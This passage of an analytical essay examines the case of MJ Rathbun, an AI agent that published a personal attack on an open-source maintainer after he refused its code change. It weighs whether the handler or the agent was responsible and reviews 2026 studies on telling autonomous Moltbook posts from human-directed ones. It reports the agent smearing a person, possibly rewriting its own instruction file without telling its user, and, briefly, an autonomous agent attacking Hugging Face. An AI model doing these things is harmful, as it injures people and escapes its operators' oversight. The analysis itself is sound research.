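He argued that the apology and the absence of further attacks didn't fit a handler who was out to cause trouble. That is reasonable, though a handler alarmed by the reaction could have ordered the apology. He also listed the handler's silence and anonymity as evidence that the handler had directed the attack. Both are about as likely either way, because a careless handler has almost as much reason as a malicious one to hide from thousands of angry strangers. The handler's later apology was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent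 that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The coin is weak evidence too. Shambaugh noted that someone had launched it within an hour or two of the story going viral. The coin would give a handler a reason to fake the whole affair, but he thought it more likely that unconnected opportunists were behind it. Since GOAT, people have launched coins on almost any AI story that gets attention. Longterm Wiki counted at least two named after the agent, one with a market value of about $569,000, and found nothing to connect their makers to the handler. It also reports that the agent had been closing cryptocurrency messages on its GitHub pages as spam, which makes it less likely that the agent was meant to promote a coin.

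That leaves a belief about how people usually run OpenClaw agents. In his first post, written before he had the activity record or the handler's statement, Shambaugh said that "more than likely" no human had told the agent to do this. He explained that people start these agents and come back a week later to see what they have done. This belief is a sensible starting point, and it probably accounts for most of the 75 percent. Willison, who also knows these programs well, was more cautious. He thought an OpenClaw bot might do such a thing on its own, but that it was "trivial" to prompt one into it.

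A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signed as Évelyne offered more useful evidence. She thought the attack differed so much in tone and concerns from the agent's other posts that she suspected a person was role-playing through it. Somebody could test this by giving several models the published SOUL.md and the refused change, running each a few hundred times, and counting the personal attacks. The result would be rough, because the handler didn't identify the models and the agent's memory of earlier sessions is missing, but it would still be useful to know whether an attack follows one refusal in ten or one in ten thousand.

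Even a low rate of attacks wouldn't rule out that the agent acted on its own, because this case became famous for being strange. If one refusal in a thousand provoked an attack, 3,000 refusals across all such agents would produce at least one attack 95 percent of the time ($1 - 0.999^{3000}$). Similarly, the rarity of malicious handlers wouldn't rule out that one was responsible.

### Who wrote "Don't stand down"

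In Shambaugh's leading explanation, either the handler wrote a combative file and left the agent to act on it, or the agent made the file combative by editing it. The second is possible because OpenClaw agents can edit this file.

Some lines in the file look human-written: "Your a scientific programming God!" and the line about the "1st ammendment" contain mistakes that a model rarely makes. Other lines read like a model's prose. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the handler said they couldn't tell when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file. They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that the file had changed there.

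That is hard to check and convenient for the handler. The file also requires the agent to tell its user whenever it changes the file, so if the agent wrote those lines, either it broke that rule or the handler missed the message. Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history, which would have settled the matter, but the handler published only one version, which might not be the one the agent was using on February 11.

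Shambaugh guessed that the truth lay in between, with a few lines from the handler and some additions by the agent. A more ordinary possibility than slow drift is that the handler asked the agent to rewrite its file. OpenClaw's documentation now includes a ready-made message for this, and the first two rules in MJ Rathbun's file, to skip polite openings and have strong opinions, match instructions in that message. A similar request would have produced a file written by a model but at a person's direction.

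The handler's role is much the same whichever of these is right. If the handler's account is true, they chose to have the agent approach strangers' projects, gave it a blog, told it to write there about its dealings with people, and let it publish without review. If the agent did edit its own instructions, the handler had allowed that and hadn't checked the changes. The agent chose the target, the accusations and the timing. Even so, an attack on some maintainer was a foreseeable result of this setup, though the handler may well not have foreseen it.

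The handler's reply "You respond, dont ask me" falls between Shambaugh's first two explanations. It approves in advance whatever the agent decides to write, without ordering an attack on anyone. The handler said they usually replied this way when the agent told them about a comment, but gave no dates. If the agent reported the refusal and got that answer, a person prompted the response without knowing what it would be.

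The agent's response was also in character. Shambaugh told Weiss that he didn't think the agent had gone far outside the rails, because the file gave it a human role and plenty of people on the internet lash out in that state of mind. A commenter on Hacker News made the same point, calling furious posts after a rejected change a time-honored tradition of free software.

### Whether the answer matters

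Shambaugh put a lot of work into this question, though he thinks the answer matters little. In his second post he called the choice between people driving swarms of agents and agents rewriting their own goals "a distinction with little difference". If the handler ordered the attack, one person can now harass thousands of people cheaply and without being traced. If nobody ordered it, software attacked a person who was in its way. Victims are no better off either way, and he thought the precise degree of autonomy was mainly of interest to safety researchers.

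He is right about the immediate damage to a reputation, because an employer who finds the post in a search will read the same accusations no matter who asked for them.

But the distinction mattered to Shambaugh himself. He wrote that the post hadn't frightened him because he knew it came from an agent, not from an obsessive person who might wish him physical harm. If the handler had ordered the attack, a person with a grudge would have been behind it. A Hacker News comment, apparently his, describes an unprompted attack as the worse possibility, since it would show both that the danger from the software is real and that deliberate attackers would find such attacks easy.

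A reader signing as "ag" objected to the argument on Shambaugh's blog. Ag argued that people in the AI business benefit from blurring the line between their own bad behavior and a program's mistakes, because they can then present everything as an innocent error. Ag also thought it "incredibly unlikely" that the agent had changed its own instructions out of nowhere. This objection counts against drift, but not against the possibility that the agent acted unprompted on a combative file that a person wrote.

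The remedies also differ. Better models and a required approval before publishing would prevent many attacks that no one ordered. They would do little against a handler who wants the attack, picks a compliant model and approves the post. Victims of such a handler need a way to find the person. Shambaugh told Weiss that this would take a subpoena to GitHub, then another to Google, and perhaps more. He also didn't consider the post libelous, so he might have had no grounds to sue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) identifies neither the handler nor the model.

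Some commenters on Hacker News wanted to skip the question by holding whoever runs a program responsible for what it does. That rule is workable for compensation and removes the incentive to blame the software, but it doesn't decide how severely to treat the person. Most people would judge someone who ordered a smear more harshly than someone who left a badly configured agent running, and another of Shambaugh's readers pointed out that blackmail, for example, is a crime only if somebody intended it.

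The rule also doesn't help anyone estimate how often ordinary handlers, who mean no harm, should expect something like this, since one case with a disputed cause is a poor basis for an estimate. On November 14, 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) cited the MJ Rathbun case while asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. He expected both directed and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common.

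## March to November 2026: can outside observation settle the question?

Shambaugh's 75 percent estimate rested mostly on a belief about how people run their agents, because the public evidence fitted an unprompted attack and an ordered one about equally well. In March 2026, Zerhoudi and colleagues argued in *Behind the Prompt* that such ambiguity is normal. They conjectured that nobody can tell from public conduct alone whether an agent made a particular post on its own or on a person's instructions, and that better tools won't change that. A month earlier, Li had called the problem "not inherently intractable" in *The Moltbook Illusion*.

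### The argument that a post can't reveal its origin

Zerhoudi and colleagues give each post $p$ a hidden label $z_p$, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a person directed it. The conjecture is that the text, time, community, votes and replies don't determine $z_p$ for any single post, provided that handlers can give their agents whatever private instructions they like beforehand. The argument goes like this:

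1. Take any post that an agent made without direction, together with everything the public can see about it.
2. A handler could have told an agent in advance to write about that topic, in that community's style, at around that time. If this is too loose to produce the same post, the handler could have dictated the exact words and the hour.
3. The directed agent would then have published the same text in the same place at the same time.
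4. Other agents react to what they can read, so the votes and replies could have been the same too. (The paper leaves this step implicit.)
5. Outsiders can't read the instruction, so everything they can see is compatible with both labels.

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning and to messages sent while the agent is running. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that direction is a matter of degree, but they treat it as yes or no because observers who can't tell the two extremes apart can't place a post between them.

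Most disputed posts fall somewhere in between. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of Moltbook, suggests that some handlers' instruction files control an agent tightly and others leave it a lot of freedom. If so, a person has shaped nearly every post on the site, and the label depends on how much shaping counts as direction. As with the gull's unattended post, people who know all the facts could still disagree about whether $z_p$ is 0 or 1, and more evidence would not change that.

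The conjecture rests entirely on the argument. Zerhoudi and colleagues had 370,737 Moltbook posts from 46,872 agents but had no record of which ones people had directed, so they couldn't measure how badly a classifier would do. Their abstract lists the impossibility among the paper's findings, which makes it sound more empirical than it is.

### Three exceptions

Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that a very fast reaction is evidence of autonomy. If a ferry runs aground and the gull jokes about it four seconds later, Ines can't have read the news, thought of an instruction and sent it. They call this evidence partial and one-directional, since a slow reaction isn't evidence either way. It is partial because Ines may have told the gull last week to mock the company whenever anything went wrong. Few of the disputed posts were also that fast. MJ Rathbun's attack appeared 30 to 40 minutes after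 the refusal, which is enough time for a handler to type an instruction.

Fast posting is weaker evidence than a fast reaction. Lewis describes another Moltbook agent, eudaemon_0, that made 6,224 comments over eleven days, some 500 to 760 characters long and thousandths of a second apart. A language model doesn't write that quickly, so the program must have prepared the comments beforehand and sent them together. As with Dominus, someone could still have chosen the subjects.

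Moltbook's own check didn't help much. The site briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a challenge meant to catch people posing as agents, then reinstated the account. In their separate April study of the site, Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the challenges began on February 25 as a math puzzle that an agent had to solve before its post became visible. Over the next week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 percent. The puzzle clearly didn't stop the spam, though it probably didn't cause the increase, since Moltbook had relaxed its rules on following other accounts at the same time. A person can paste a math puzzle into a chatbot, and an agent following a person's directions can solve one as well as an agent acting on its own.

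The second exception is for large groups. If some outward sign tends to go with being directed, then agents with the sign should behave differently on average from agents without it, and with enough agents an observer can measure the difference precisely. Hoeffding's inequality gives the precision. For $n$ independent measurements between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

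$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked the agents by five signs, including a verified email address, a link to an owner's account and Moltbook's reputation score, and compared the top 40 percent with the bottom 40 percent. Each group had about 18,750 agents, enough to estimate a percentage to within one point 95 percent of the time. The top group posted in more communities, varied its style more, and was much less likely to post once and stop.

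It also posted at less regular times. By Li's test, the agents with the best credentials would look more human-run than the others. Perhaps attentive owners verify their email addresses and prompt their agents more often, or perhaps these agents respond more to what others write. The precision doesn't help with this, because nobody knows whether any of the five signs is associated with human direction.

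The last exception is disclosure. The conjecture assumes that outsiders can't see how an agent is set up, so a platform could partly solve the problem by publishing every agent's standing instructions. However, a handler could still send messages during a run, and readers would need some assurance, such as remote attestation, that the published file was the one in use.

### Possible and equally likely

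Zerhoudi and colleagues establish that both explanations of a post remain possible, but the evidence can still favor one of them, as in the MJ Rathbun case. Similarly, twenty heads in a row don't prove that a coin is biased, since a fair coin can produce them, but they are a very good reason to think it is.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an agent is as likely to be independent as directed, and that 60 percent of independent agents post at regular times, compared with 20 percent of directed ones. An observer who sees regular timing should then conclude that

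$$P(\text{independent} \mid \text{regular}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

Irregular timing would have lowered the probability to 33 percent. So timing is useful evidence here, although it settles nothing.

Now suppose that handlers hear about the test and start using timers. As more directed agents post regularly, the evidence loses its value:

| Directed agents that post regularly | Probability that a regular poster is independent |
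| --- | --- |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 43% |

If handlers imitate the timing of independent agents perfectly, timing no longer helps the observer, who is back at 50 percent. If they make it even more regular than that of independent agents, regular timing becomes slight evidence that a person is directing the agent.

The conjecture allows "arbitrary private instructions", which include instructions to act exactly as an independent agent would. Public conduct would not reveal a handler who gave them. But many handlers are careless or have no reason to hide, so whether outsiders can learn anything depends on what handlers are like, and the conjecture assumes nothing about that.

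Li was replying to the Network Contagion Research Institute, which had analyzed about 47,000 early Moltbook posts and called attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Li is right that timing can shift the odds, and the conjecture doesn't contradict this. But an observer needs both percentages in the illustration to know by how much, and Li had neither. Li also argued that the rhythm is hard to fake because keeping to four-hour gaps over dozens of posts takes sustained effort. That is true for a person posting by hand, but a timer can keep the same gaps without that effort.

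Li replied that a handler who used a timer would still leave signs in the content. Two separate signals, each as good as the one in the illustration, would together raise the probability of independence from 50 to 90 percent. But two such signals would also tend to occur together. With half the agents directed, the association between them (Cramér's V) would be about 0.17, whereas Li measured 0.04 between timing and content. So at least one of the two is a much weaker sign of direction than the illustration assumes, unless nearly all the agents are directed or nearly all are independent.

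Even a perfect verdict on an account wouldn't settle an argument about one of its posts. If Ines leaves the gull alone for 500 posts and then types the 501st, an accusation, the account is still mostly independent, but she wrote the accusation. Handlers also have the most reason to write the posts that people argue about, so an observer who judges a startling post by the account's average will probably underestimate the chance that a person was involved.

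### Agents that resemble their owners

An agent's writing may reflect its owner. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared 44,588 posts by 10,659 Moltbook agents, all from the site's first week, with 69,559 of their owners' tweets. The researchers could link agents to owners because owners had to claim their agents through an X account.

They scored owners and their agents on 43 features covering topics, values, mood and style. On 37 of them, owners who scored high tended to have agents that did too. For example, owners who tweeted about cryptocurrency tended to have agents that wrote about it, and owners who used a lot of capital letters tended to have agents that did the same.

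The correlations were weak. Among the 37, they ranged from 0.02 to 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match, and even 0.17 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation between agents. Luo and colleagues had at most ten tweets per owner, which would weaken any measured resemblance, and they cite earlier work that found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.15 between one person's style on two platforms. The effect is probably real and not trivial, but it is far too weak to show whether a particular owner was involved in a particular post.

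Explicit instructions don't seem to be the whole explanation. About half of the agents had no public profile text, and 33 of the 37 resemblances held up among those agents alone. Luo and colleagues think the likeliest channel is everyday use, in which an agent works with its owner's files and messages and picks up the owner's habits. They couldn't see the private instruction files or the conversations, so they say the evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, owners can influence what their agents write without meaning to, much as Ayrey's chat logs gave Truth Terminal a personality he hadn't planned.

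Some owners may simply have typed the posts themselves. Luo and colleagues tried to remove those accounts with two tests. The first flagged agents that showed at least three of four signs of a person's daily rhythm: hardly any posts between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern time, a silence of more than 12 hours, very uneven hourly post counts, and nearly all posts on a weekend. The second used Li's threshold, a coefficient of variation above 1. The resemblance remained, with 36 of the 37 features still significant after the first test and 32 after the second.

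| Test | Agents flagged as possibly human-run | Share of all 10,659 | Share of the 4,197 with enough posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily rhythm | 942 | 8.8% | 22% |
| Evenness of gaps | 2,142 | 20.1% | 51% |

The last column gives the figures comparable to Li's. Both tests need at least three posts from an agent, and 6,462 agents had fewer, so they couldn't be flagged whoever was running them. Among the rest, the gap test flagged 51 percent, close to Li's 54.8 percent. The headline figure of 20.1 percent is lower mostly because so many agents had barely posted.

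The daily-rhythm test also has problems. An agent that makes three posts at random hours will have none in the overnight window 30 percent of the time ($(2/3)^3$). The data ended on Monday, February 2, so an agent that joined the Saturday before would have done most of its posting on a weekend no matter who ran it. The test uses Eastern time, so posts that an owner in Tokyo typed every afternoon would appear to have been made overnight.

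### Thirty minutes or four hours

Luo and colleagues say agents wake every 30 minutes by default, the setting for OpenClaw's own timer. Li says four hours or more, which was Moltbook's instruction for how often to visit the site until it also became 30 minutes on February 5.

The length of the interval makes no difference to an agent that posts every time it wakes. It matters a great deal for an agent that often wakes and says nothing. Take an agent that posts five times a day, which is the median Li found for the human-influenced group, and suppose it picks those five occasions at random. The formula for skipped check-ins, $\sqrt{1-p}$, gives:

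| Check-ins per day | Share that lead to a post | Coefficient of variation | Li's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (every four hours) | 83% | 0.41 | Regular |
| 48 (every 30 minutes) | 10% | 0.95 | Mixed, almost irregular |

In both cases, the agent posted equally often and nobody intervened. With the shorter interval, chance alone would push some agents past the threshold of 1 and into the human-influenced group. An outsider who doesn't know how often an agent wakes can't work out how regular its posts should be, and the handler can choose any interval.

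### Regular posting with an owner behind it

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, which examines why a few agents keep producing varied posts while most grow repetitive. Before the interviews, they started from 13.5 million posts and comments and kept only the 30,076 agents that ran on a regular schedule. All 11 owners had given their agents guidance or source material. Owners of the more original agents also tended to change what they supplied when the output became repetitive.

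These agents kept to a regular schedule while people steered what they wrote about, a combination Li's data couldn't identify. If the 11 owners had been a random sample, their unanimous answer would make it very likely that more than three quarters of all owners do something similar ($0.05^{1/11} \approx 0.76$). But the sample wasn't random. Lai and colleagues could contact only owners they could identify, and people who agree to be interviewed about their agent are probably more involved with it than most. The study also defined a regular schedule differently from Li, allowing one gap of more than a week, so it doesn't provide the missing error rate for Li's test.

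By November, researchers who borrowed the timing test were drawing weaker conclusions from it. In *Manufactured Authenticity*, Long and Huang (2026) studied 50,895 wallets that had each launched at least 15 coins on pump.fun, the site where GOAT began. They cited Li's test as a reason to look at regular timing, but treated regularity only as "automation-consistent", meaning that a script could have produced it. They sorted the wallets into four groups by launch speed and the text of the coins' descriptions, used timing only to describe the groups afterward, and warned that the groups don't show which wallets were automated.

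The fastest group shows why the caution was sensible. Its wallets typically launched 29 coins per active day, with a median gap of about five minutes, which suggests a script. But the launches all fell within a few hours of the day, with none on weekends. Someone who sits down on a weekday and starts a script would produce this pattern. The test of daily rhythm would then correctly point to a person, even though a script made the launches.

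Long and Huang propose that platforms show how activity came about instead of trying to label accounts. A coin's page might state that its creator had launched 47 coins in the past five days, which buyers could use without knowing whether a person or a program launched them. Long and Huang acknowledge that creators could stay just under the threshold for a notice, and that buyers might put too much trust in a coin without one.

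### Finding a trace and finding none

Zerhoudi and colleagues searched the agents' posts in their March collection for telltale wording and found private information, such as passwords, locations or the owner's identity, in 26.8 percent of them. They call this kind of leak one-directional as well: "Its presence suggests possible orchestration, but its absence proves nothing."

An example with invented numbers shows where the asymmetry comes from. Suppose 30 percent of directed posts contain a giveaway, compared with 2 percent of independent ones. If a post is equally likely to be either kind, finding a giveaway raises the probability that it was directed to 94 percent. Finding none lowers it only to 42 percent, because most directed posts don't contain one either. So "proves nothing" is slightly too strong for handlers in general, but it is about right for a handler who removes anything incriminating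 before posting, and people with something to hide are the most likely to do that.

The kind of information leaked also matters. An agent that mentions its owner's city reveals only that it has an owner, which everybody knew. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6 percent of the agents had disclosed at least one personal detail that wasn't in their public profile, and that 47 percent of the posts doing so were negative or mocking. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. It is hard to imagine the owner ordering that post, so a leak of this sort is, if anything, a sign that nobody was checking. A stray piece of the instruction itself, such as a request to publish the text at three o'clock, would be much better evidence that a person had directed the post.

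Private records could settle more of these cases, but it is hard to bring them together. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the victim of a harmful agent can see what the agent did and where the traffic came from, but not which company's model was behind it. That company has logs tied to a customer's account, but no efficient way to use an outside complaint to find the right session. When an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, its staff contained the attack and began to reconstruct it. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. The origin of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected.

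Even a model company's complete logs wouldn't show whether the handler edited the text afterward, and the company would have no logs if the handler ran the model at home.
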